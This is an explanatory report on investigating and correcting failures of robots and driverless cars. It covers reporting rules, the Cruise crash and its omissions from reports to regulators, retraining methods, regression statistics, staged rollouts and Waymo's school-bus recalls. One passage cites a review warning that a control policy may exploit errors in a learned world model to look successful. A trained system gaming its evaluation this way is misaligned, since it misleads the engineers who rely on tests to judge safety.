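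Driverless cars can also endanger people by being in the way. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 about cars that had entered active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Even if a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, the order requires no report unless the car contributed to a physical impact.

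The 2025 version of the order also requires fewer crashes to be reported. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises NHTSA for no longer requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes where the only result is that a vehicle is towed away, and argues that the agency should have strengthened the programme.

If companies had to report every near miss, their counts would be hard to compare. One company might count any hard braking, while another might count only the times a vehicle came within half a metre of a pedestrian. The company with the most careful monitoring would look the most dangerous. Reporting also takes time. NHTSA estimates that its changes to the order cut the annual burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

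A short list of specific reportable acts would avoid much of this. Passing an extended stop arm or entering a closed lane is fairly easy to define, and a robotaxi's maker can search its driving records for both. British workplace law already lists dangerous occurrences that employers must report even if nobody was hurt. The American medical-device rule comes closest to addressing recurrence, because it covers malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.

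### Investigators and regulators

Two American agencies examined the Santa Monica crash. NHTSA is a regulator whose investigation can lead to a recall. The NTSB, an independent investigator, will determine a probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. It can compel companies to hand over evidence but cannot order them to change anything.

Koopman expects a full NTSB investigation to take 12 to 24 months. A fleet's software may change many times in that period, so nobody should wait for the final report before correcting a known fault. The report is still valuable because it is public, while a company's own findings may stay secret, and because it can address the whole industry, including regulators and school districts.

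Recommendations don't always lead to action. In 2021, Koopman listed six, dating back to 2015, for which the NTSB had rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. One of them was the recommendation on safety self-assessments that followed the Tempe crash.

A regulator can demand far more detail than appears in a crash report. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to supply the software version for each school-bus incident, video of any remote assistance, and Waymo's account of the causes. It also asked for the camera video alongside synchronised images of the path the car planned and the movements it predicted for other road users. With these, NHTSA's engineers could check whether a car had failed to predict that a child would cross or had predicted it and driven on. If the images did not explain a decision, Waymo had to add others that did.

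The maximum penalty for not answering is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach the $139 million limit, so a large company probably has more to fear from a recall or the loss of a permit.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates enforcement from safety investigation. The government authorises vehicles and can suspend an authorisation or fine a company. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles and can enter premises and obtain evidence. Their role is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

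Keeping blame out of an investigation encourages people to be frank. A remote agent who expects to lose her job may not admit that she answered without looking properly at the image. But the Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, so that a company that hides evidence can still be punished.

### Finding a cause in a learned system

Investigators can often trace an ordinary machine's failure to a broken part. When a robot controlled by a trained model fails, every parameter may be exactly as training left it, so they have to run experiments to find the cause.

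In the simplest experiment, engineers replay the recorded sensor readings through the same software version and look for the first wrong estimate. They can also run a corrected version on the recording and check whether it brakes sooner.

A replay cannot show what would have happened after the corrected version acted differently from the original. Suppose the corrected version brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the original kept its speed. After 1.5 seconds, the corrected car would be 4.5 metres behind the original car's position, so the recording would no longer match what its cameras would record. A pedestrian might also have reacted to the braking.

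To test possible causes, engineers rebuild the scene in simulation and change one factor at a time. If an arm knocks over a glass in 40 of 50 runs with low sunlight and in 3 of 50 with the light behind it, the sunlight contributes to most of the failures, at least in the simulator. The result depends on how accurate the simulation is. For example, a simulator that renders wet roads badly could hide a real effect of rain or show a false one.

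Changing one factor at a time can also mislead investigators. If a robot misses a hand whenever there is either glare or a dark glove, and the accident involved both, removing only one makes no difference, so an investigator might wrongly rule out both. The opposite was probably true of the Amazon drones that fell in the rain, where either better lidar readings or a backup sensor would have prevented the crash. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of factors, and they may find several causes that are each worth correcting.

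Another method traces the failure back to the training examples. The direct way is to remove one demonstration, retrain the robot and measure the change in performance, but repeating this for thousands of demonstrations would take far too long. Agia uses influence functions, which estimate the change without retraining:

change in performance ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the removed example's error changes with the network's parameters, and ∇f describes how performance changes with them. H describes how sharply the average training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

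In a simple example, a robot has one parameter, the gap it leaves between a cup and the edge of a table. Training sets this to the average gap in ten demonstrations. Nine of them left 10 centimetres and one careless one left none, so the robot leaves 9. If the error is half the squared difference between the robot's gap and the demonstrated one, then H = 1 and the careless demonstration has ∇ℓ = 9 − 0 = 9. If the gap itself is the measure of performance, then ∇f = 1, and the formula predicts that removing the careless demonstration would widen the gap by 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 centimetres. Retraining without it would actually widen the gap by 1 centimetre, from 9 to 10.

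A real robot's performance depends on a long series of actions. Agia's method, CUPID, scores each recorded run 1 for success or −1 for failure and combines each demonstration's effects on the robot's actions across those runs. Agia reports that choosing demonstrations this way improved control policies trained on data of mixed quality, and that CUPID could identify demonstrations that taught the robot accidental cues.

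However, one incident supplies only one run, which is weak evidence for ranking thousands of demonstrations. The formula is also an approximation, and its assumptions hold less well for large networks. More basically, the method can rank only the demonstrations it is given. If a robot failed because nobody had demonstrated how to handle a wet floor, no existing demonstration caused the failure, although the method can help engineers choose which new ones to add.

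Investigators also need to know where else the robot would fail. RoboMD, which Sagar, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to find failures. The program changes the robot's surroundings, for instance the colour of the table or the size of an object, and earns a reward when the robot's control policy fails. A model that relates images to written descriptions then helps estimate the chance of failure under changes the program has not tried.

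Such a search can show that a spill blamed on a red pan also happens with any shiny pan. It does not establish what caused the original spill, and it is unlikely to find failures that involve changes very different from the kinds engineers included. If they left out moving children, for example, a search that finds no failures is not evidence that the robot is safe around them.

Concluding that "the model was wrong" doesn't help engineers decide what to change, because it is true of almost every failure of a learned robot. A useful finding identifies the conditions, the first wrong estimate, the best available explanation for it, and the safeguard that should have caught it. It should also include a prediction that engineers can test, such as that the failure will disappear from the simulation once the robot keeps track of objects that pass out of view.

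### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. The Nissan driver fled.

Then the Cruise car began to pull over, with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

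Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the car's side. The car therefore tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed its cars to do after some minor collisions so that they would not block traffic. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout, but the software did not keep track of her as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

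Given these findings, engineers could improve how the software classifies impacts or make it keep track of a person who disappears under the bumper. They could also keep the car still after any contact with a person, which would protect the next person hit even if the software misclassified the impact again. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

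Cruise's handling of the evidence did as much damage to the company as the crash. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also commissioned, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise representatives planned to play the video without commentary. In several meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's early press statements also described the first impact but left out the dragging.

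California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage only on 13 October. Cruise disputed that it had withheld the footage. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

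Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order. It filed the first report within the one-day deadline then in force, so a faster deadline would not have helped. A specific question about what the car did after the first impact could have helped. In its 2025 request to Waymo, NHTSA asked for video up to the car's final rest. The same request to Cruise would have covered the dragging.

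Cruise's penalties over the following year totaled about $2.1 million. California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, and in September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

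## Correcting a learned system and testing the correction

Once investigators know the conditions of a failure and the robot's first wrong estimate, engineers can decide what to change. They then have to show that the change worked, which can take far longer than making it if the failure was rare.

### Four kinds of correction

Suppose investigators trace a kitchen robot's oil spill to glare from the low sun on steel. The glare made the vision software misjudge the position of the pan's handle by a few centimetres, so the gripper caught the rim and tipped the pan. The table compares the maker's main options, with rough estimates of how long each takes.

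| Correction | Time needed | What it covers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operating domain | Hours to days | Any failure that needs the excluded conditions, whatever its cause | The robot does less, and the weakness remains |
| Add a hand-written rule | Days to weeks | Cases that the rule describes and the sensors detect | The rule may trigger at the wrong time or clash with other software |
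| Collect examples and retrain | Hours for one narrow skill, weeks or more for a large system | Situations similar to the new examples | Behaviour may change in unrelated situations |
| Redesign a component | Months | A whole class of failures, including some that no training data could fix | Other components may depend on the old design, and old test results may no longer apply |

The same evening, the maker could stop all its robots from frying in oil. That would work even if the investigators were wrong about the sunlight. But customers would lose a function they paid for, and a robot could still misjudge the handle of a pan of boiling water. Banning frying only when the sun is low would restrict customers less, but it would protect people only if glare was the cause.

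A hand-written rule might stop the arm whenever the estimated position of the handle jumps by more than 2 centimetres between camera frames. Engineers can read this rule and test it directly, but it won't help if the glare shifts the estimate gradually, and a harmless flicker could stop the arm while it is holding a full pan in mid-air. A rule that works in most cases can be disastrous in others, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

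Retraining can cover variation that nobody could write down as a rule, such as all the ways sunlight falls on different pans. It can also involve removing examples, such as careless demonstrations that Agia's method ranks as harmful. But the new parameters may also change how the robot behaves in situations unrelated to glare.

Some failures can be corrected only by redesigning the system. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving system that represents an ambulance and a large white car identically. The system should pull over for the ambulance and carry on past the car, but its control policy cannot respond correctly to both because it receives the same input for each. No amount of extra data would fix this, since a version retrained to pull over for ambulances would also pull over for large white cars.

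Engineers could add an input that distinguishes the two, such as a siren detector. Until then, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest using human feedback to train a separate model that predicts where the robot has such blind spots, so that the robot can ask a person for help there. They tested the idea in two games, not in traffic.

### From an intervention to a new version

Retraining often depends on people who watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that later studies use as a baseline for comparison. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. Engineers also train a classifier to judge from camera images whether an attempt has succeeded, using about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The robot then practises while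 an operator watches. If the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the operator briefly steers the arm with a 3D mouse.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for practice. The operator's corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store. Operators intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that finish the task for the robot, because the algorithm then overestimates how promising the earlier situations were.

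The mix of old demonstrations and corrections matters because corrections are usually scarce. Suppose a maker has 1,000 old demonstrations and 50 corrections. If the algorithm draws at random from one pooled set, fewer than 5% of its examples will be corrections, and the robot's behaviour may barely change. If it draws half its examples from each group, each correction comes up 20 times as often as each old demonstration. The robot will probably learn the correction quickly, but it may also pick up accidental cues from those 50 episodes, such as the position of the window in the kitchen where they took place.

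Recorded runs need labels too, because even a failed run contains some good actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence handles this with a method called RECAP. A person marks each run as a success or a failure. A network called a value function then learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. In simplified form, the score for a movement is

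advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

If the robot has an estimated 100 steps left before a movement and 80 left after ten steps, the advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, so the robot made more progress than expected. If the estimate fell only to 95, the advantage is −5. Software labels each action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The control policy trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot goes back to work, engineers keep the label set to positive, which steers the policy towards better actions.

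Amin and colleagues give every human correction a positive label, which assumes that the operator's action is always good. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Physical Intelligence's expert operators may do better.

The eight also tended to take over when the robot stalled. This is worrying for safety because a robot that moves smoothly towards a disaster might get no correction until it is too late.

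Humanoids are probably harder to correct, because the operator has to control many joints at once. *ROVE* (2026) treats humanoid corrections as a mix of good and bad, and cites evidence that a mismatched takeover can cause abrupt jumps in a robot's hand movements and worse behaviour afterwards. One remedy is to filter out poor corrections before training, as *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) proposes.

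*OHP-RL* (2026) notes that the quality and coverage of human interventions limit how well a robot can perform if it only imitates them. Amin and colleagues add that taking over disrupts the task, and that operators cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed by taking over. The team uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leaves the details to the robot's own practice.

### Recent results on physical robots

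Luo and colleagues report that HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all 12 individual tasks in their main comparison, including fitting a memory card into a motherboard and a belt onto pulleys. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. But each control policy learned a single task in one laboratory setup, so these results provide little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

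RECAP starts from a general model and specialises it. On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one particular mistake, which is closer to what a maker has to do after an incident. They laid a T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the robot to misfold it, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, without any human corrections.

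Progress was less steady in box assembly. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original figure after the second. A maker that released the version from the first round would have given its customers slower robots, even though a larger share of attempts succeeded.

In 2026, researchers moved from a few robots to fleets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one control policy on eight tasks with 16 two-armed robots, using demonstrations, failures, corrections and the robots' own attempts. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of new data, the policy's average score was 0.95, versus 0.76 for a version trained only on demonstrations. The score gives partial credit on the four longest tasks, so 0.95 is not a success rate.

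*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots. Control policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average across five tasks, and human corrections raised this to 81.0%. From then on, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of its recording from just before the end and found the most similar moments in successful runs, typically ten. Training then used those moments more often, and average success rose to 97.3%.

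The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, and each robot attempted each task 60 times. On one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the robots failed twice in 120 attempts. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, and even 0.5% would be far too high for a robot carrying hot oil.

Other research aims to reduce human supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL across five tasks with a physical arm, and an 8.6% gain in average success.

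### How a correction can fail

A correction may prevent the recorded incident from recurring but not other failures of the same kind. The T-shirt experiment used a single orange shirt in a fixed starting position, so it doesn't show whether the robot would also get the collar right on a blue shirt lying at an angle. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, corrections from a single robot sometimes made the control policy worse on the three harder tasks, possibly because the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

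More varied examples should help. Wang and colleagues include recordings of people deliberately guiding robots through different kinds of failure. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes IntervenGen, a method that starts from a few human corrections and automatically generates more for the same failure. After the oil spill, engineers could use such methods to vary the pan, the angle of the sun and the position of the stove, though they would still have to guess which variations matter.

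Retraining can also erase older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen because a network's skills share many parameters. Retraining only on sunny kitchens, for example, does nothing to keep errors low in dark ones. Wang and colleagues saw a small decline of this kind in a comparison method that relied on imitation. The method raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85, but the score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. They suggest that inconsistent human corrections caused the drop, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

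Engineers guard against forgetting in several ways. Wang and colleagues mix old data into every update and, once the robots are at work, train only the part of the network that generates actions. Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the same pretrained model and use all the data collected for the task so far, because they found this helped prevent gradual drift.

Another defence is to leave the main model unchanged. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small additional network that adjusts the main model's proposed actions during the most delicate stage of a task. Learning to insert an Ethernet plug took 15 minutes of robot data and two hours in total. If the small network works only during that stage, any new errors should be limited to it. The improvement may be smaller, however. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*,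 this method reached about 85% success with one robot, compared with 97.3% for fleet training from the same starting point.

How far a bad update spreads depends partly on how many skills share a model. Physical Intelligence says that its *π0.7* (2026), a single general model, performs as well as versions specialised for one task. A maker with such a model would not have to fix the same weakness in a dozen specialised models, but one careless update could damage all of its robots' skills.

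A correction can also improve one module and break another, as happened in Waymo's school-bus regression. Suppose the kitchen robot's new vision software locates the handle more accurately but takes 50 milliseconds longer. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 2.5 centimetres in that time. If engineers tuned the gripper's timing to the old software, the robot may now miss the handle despite locating it correctly.

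### Newly broken and newly fixed cases

An overall success rate can hide regressions. If the old version of a robot's software passes 9,000 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new version passes 9,300 of the same scenarios, the new version may still fail some that the old one passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 8,800 | 200 |
| Old version fails | 500 | 500 |

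The new version fixes 500 scenarios and breaks 200, which gives the net gain of 300. The negative flip rate is the share of all scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails:

negative flip rate = 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%

The new version fails 700 scenarios, and 200 of those failures, almost 30%, are new. Customers who had learned to trust the robot in those 200 situations would have no warning that it now fails in them.

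An update can raise the success rate and still make the robot more dangerous. Suppose all 500 repaired failures were minor, while 10 of the 200 new ones are severe. If minor failures have a weight of 1 and severe ones a weight of 100, the repairs remove 500 units of harm and the new failures add 190 + 10 × 100 = 1,190, even though the success rate rises from 90% to 93%. Engineers should therefore examine each newly broken case, or at least every severe one, before relying on the average success rate.

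Some flips are noise from the randomness in many control policies. If a robot has a 95% chance of passing each scenario, two independent runs of the same software will show a negative flip in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of scenarios on average, or 475 out of 10,000. Engineers can measure this noise by comparing the old version with itself, and reduce it by running each scenario several times.

### How many clean encounters count as proof

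After a correction, a robot's maker would like to report that the failure has not happened again. This is stronger evidence that the correction worked if the failure has had more chances to happen.

Let p be the probability of failure in each encounter with the dangerous situation. If encounters are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

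(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot gets through n independent encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. Luo and colleagues' robots assembled a complete set of IKEA shelves in 10 out of 10 attempts, which gives an exact upper bound of 26%, compared with 30% from the approximation.

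Now suppose that the kitchen robot's gripper used to catch the rim of the pan once in every 1,000 encounters with glare. If the update made no difference, the chance of 300 clean encounters would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so 300 clean encounters are almost no evidence that the update worked. About 3,000 would bring the chance down to 5%, and even then the maker would have shown only that the rate has fallen, perhaps only slightly.

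A useful correction can easily fail such a test. If an update halves the failure rate, engineers should expect 1.5 failures in 3,000 encounters and have only a 22% chance of seeing none. If they see one failure, they would need about 4,700 encounters in total to make the same claim at 95% confidence. They should decide beforehand how long the test will last and how they will treat a failure, because a test that continues until the result looks good no longer gives 95% confidence.

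The old rate is often uncertain as well. If "once in 1,000" comes from three failures in 3,000 encounters, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000.

These calculations also assume that the encounters are independent, but three thousand sunny mornings in one kitchen mostly test the same window and pan. The 120 attempts in *Learning from Fleet Experience* came from only two robots, too few to show how much robots of the same model differ.

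Waiting for enough encounters with a rare situation may be impractical. Even a fleet that met the situation once a day would need more than eight years to accumulate 3,000 encounters.

### Scenario suites, simulation and world models

Engineers can get evidence faster by recreating conditions in which the failure happens often. If they rebuild the kitchen with the sun at the same angle and the old version catches the rim in 40 of 50 runs, they no longer need thousands of encounters to test a correction in that scene. If the update made no difference, the robot would have a 0.8% chance of passing three runs in a row. Three passes would therefore be strong evidence about that kitchen, but engineers have to vary the scene to learn about others.

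A scenario suite is a stored collection of such tests, including past failures and the variations engineers have built around them. Every new version has to pass the suite, so it can catch an old failure that returns years later, after the people who fixed it have left. Like the LIBERO benchmark, the suite becomes less useful if engineers train on its scenarios or repeatedly choose whichever version scores best on them. Some scenarios should therefore stay hidden from the people who develop the correction.

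Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of variations and safe to include a child beside the stove. But more runs reduce only the statistical uncertainty. Suppose that before an update, glare caused the robot to catch the rim in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and that the simulator can reproduce four-fifths of those failures. The remaining fifth occurred in 1 of every 5,000 encounters. The update could pass a million simulated encounters and still fail at that rate in real kitchens.

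Testing in a simulator can miss errors involving objects that the simulator lacks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A car trained there does not learn to pull over for them, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

Engineers write most simulators by hand, but they can also train one from recordings. This kind of simulator, called a learned world model, predicts what the robot's sensors would record after a given action. It can simulate things that are hard to program, such as the way a towel folds. Its predictions are least reliable in situations that are rare in its training data, which are often the situations that caused the robot's failure.

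*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a control policy may exploit errors in a world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a gripper can pass through the rim of a pan, training will favour movements that go through the rim, since they look quick and successful. According to the review, world models are useful for comparing candidate versions and predicting risks, but they do not replace physical measurements or independent safety mechanisms.

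Engineers can check the simulator by running the old version in it first. If real robots caught the rim three times in 3,000 encounters and the simulated robot never does in 100,000, the simulator probably lacks whatever caused the failure, and a clean result for the new version would not show that the update fixed the problem. A simulator that reproduces the old failures under the right conditions is more trustworthy, but the update may have introduced new failures that it doesn't reproduce.

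### Releasing a correction in stages

Engineers should first reproduce the failure with the old version, since a test that the faulty software passes cannot show that the new software is better. They should then test the correction in the same scene and in variations that they did not use for training. After that, they should run the full suite of older scenarios and examine the negative flips. Physical trials should come last and start with a pan of cold water, so that if the robot repeats the old mistake, it spills water on the floor without burning anyone.

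Even a thorough test misses some errors, so the first release should reach only a few robots. Suppose the maker has 10,000 kitchen robots and installs the update on 100 of them, chosen at random. If each one encounters glare on a pan once a day, the group will encounter it 3,000 times in a month. The maker could keep its ban on hot oil during that month and monitor how often the gripper touches the rim. Rim contacts are a better early warning than burns because they happen more often and most do no harm.

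The maker should also set a limit before the release begins. For example, it could halt the release if there are two or more rim contacts in the 3,000 encounters. If the update made no difference and the rate is still 1 in 1,000, the chance of halting is 80%. If the update cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance of halting by mistake is about 4%. A limit of one contact would halt a useless update 95% of the time, but it would also halt the good one 26% of the time.

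If the update made contact much more common, at one in every 100 encounters, the 100 robots that had it would reach the limit of two contacts in about two days. The other 9,900 would still have the old software.

Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for an optimistic maker to explain away bad results. After the first contact, an engineer can always find something unusual about that kitchen and argue that the case should not count. A written limit also gives a regulator something definite to check if the update needs approval.

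Wang and colleagues sent a new version to all 16 robots in their research fleet every 50 training steps. This made sense in an experiment designed to learn quickly under supervision, but in people's homes it would expose every customer to each new version before anyone had tested it. RECAP collects data in batches and retrains between them, and the *Physical AI* review notes that this leaves time for an independent test of each version.

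The early robots should also work in conditions that represent those of the rest of the fleet. A maker that begins with customers in one sunny city will learn little about dark kitchens, and a month of testing in June will include little of the low winter sun that caused the spill. The maker would have to keep monitoring rim contacts through the following winter and be ready to reinstate the ban on hot oil.

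## Three robotaxi recalls and whether the failures came back

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed three recalls concerning how its cars handled stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Similar incidents followed all three corrections, though some of those incidents probably had a different cause. Outsiders rarely find out whether a correction worked after robots return to service, but in these cases federal filings, school-bus cameras and passengers provided a record of what the cars did next.

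### How a software recall works

Vehicle makers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve new technology in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If a safety defect turns up later, the maker files a report with the agency describing the defect, how it was discovered, the number of vehicles involved and the planned remedy. An NHTSA investigation may prompt this report. These investigations usually begin as a preliminary evaluation and can grow into a more detailed engineering analysis. In all three cases, Waymo's own Safety Board decided to issue the recall.

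In each of its three reports, Waymo said that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the fault, presumably because they all ran the same faulty software. When a recall is for a defective mechanical part, often only a fraction of the vehicles have the fault.

A maker can file a recall report before it has a final remedy, but it must amend the report once it has one. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, also lists the eight quarterly and three annual follow-up reports that the law then requires. These reports mainly count repaired vehicles, which is useful when owners ignore recall letters. But a robotaxi company can repair its whole fleet within days or weeks, and the count doesn't show whether the repair works.

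NHTSA can examine that question by opening a recall query to check whether the remedy is adequate and the recall covered enough vehicles. In October 2026, for example, NHTSA opened a query into Ford Maverick pickups after five owners complained that their rear-view cameras still froze in reverse, despite a software update meant to prevent it. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, but it can lead the maker to widen the recall or file a new one.

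### The school-bus regression

Novelty alone doesn't explain Waymo's failure with school buses. Its cars encounter them every school day, and the software already had features designed for them. In many of the recorded violations, the car slowed or stopped before driving on, so it had responded to the bus in some way.

The regression came from a clash between those features, which keep the cars from blocking buses, and the new predictions in the August 2025 release. The corrected software gives staying put for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. The main dates, mostly from NHTSA's copy of the recall report, are:

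| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new prediction software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph and then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo committee decides to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
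| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA as number 25E084 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

The last car received the update 56 days after the first known event. On the day of that event, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, which prompted NHTSA's evaluation. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then swung around the front of the bus and drove down its left side. According to NHTSA, it passed close to students who were getting off. The recall report doesn't say where the first known event happened, so it and the Atlanta case could be the same incident.

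The regression probably doesn't account for all the violations. Atlanta's school district counted six "since May", the last of them on 11 November. If the first happened in May, it came three months before the software release that Waymo blamed. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the regression, all between 25 September and 14 November, but police in the Austin school district had issued 19 by the end of November. That leaves at least seven that Waymo had not linked to the regression. Fixing the regression completely could therefore have left other causes in place.

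### The dispute in Austin

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that it had updated the software, but the release had only begun that day. The district recorded five more violations before it wrote to the company on 20 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old version.

In its letter, Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. It refused, and the district's police chief told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). The district could issue citations and threaten to sue, but it had no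 evident way to force the cars off the road.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or would stop operating during those hours, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The timing suggests that the email had some influence, although the board was also reviewing the company's own risk analysis.

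Another car passed an Austin bus on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Students were boarding, and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the police chief's statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). The car had plenty of time to detect the signals, so a late reaction seems unlikely to explain the failure.

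In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A parking lot lets engineers try different buses and angles of approach, but it lacks the surrounding traffic that the software has to predict. The regression came from errors in those predictions. Four hours is far too short to measure the rate of a rare failure.

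Waymo's defence was that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, compared with 24 by Waymo's cars from the start of the school year to mid-January. Because Waymo's cars are a small share of Austin's traffic, a fair comparison would need the number of times they encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA requested that figure in December 2025, but Waymo does not appear to have published it.

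The district had reason to object even if Waymo's rate was lower. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), one car in Austin stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. A low average rate is not very reassuring if the company knows about a specific fault and has announced that it is fixed, but its cars are still passing school buses.

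### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, but a remote agent then sent the car past the bus. It was light out and the weather was clear.

NTSB investigators worked out from video that three human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No".

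The prompt combined two questions, which may have contributed to the mistake. The agent's answer could have meant either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the road was open. The NTSB has not published an explanation for the error.

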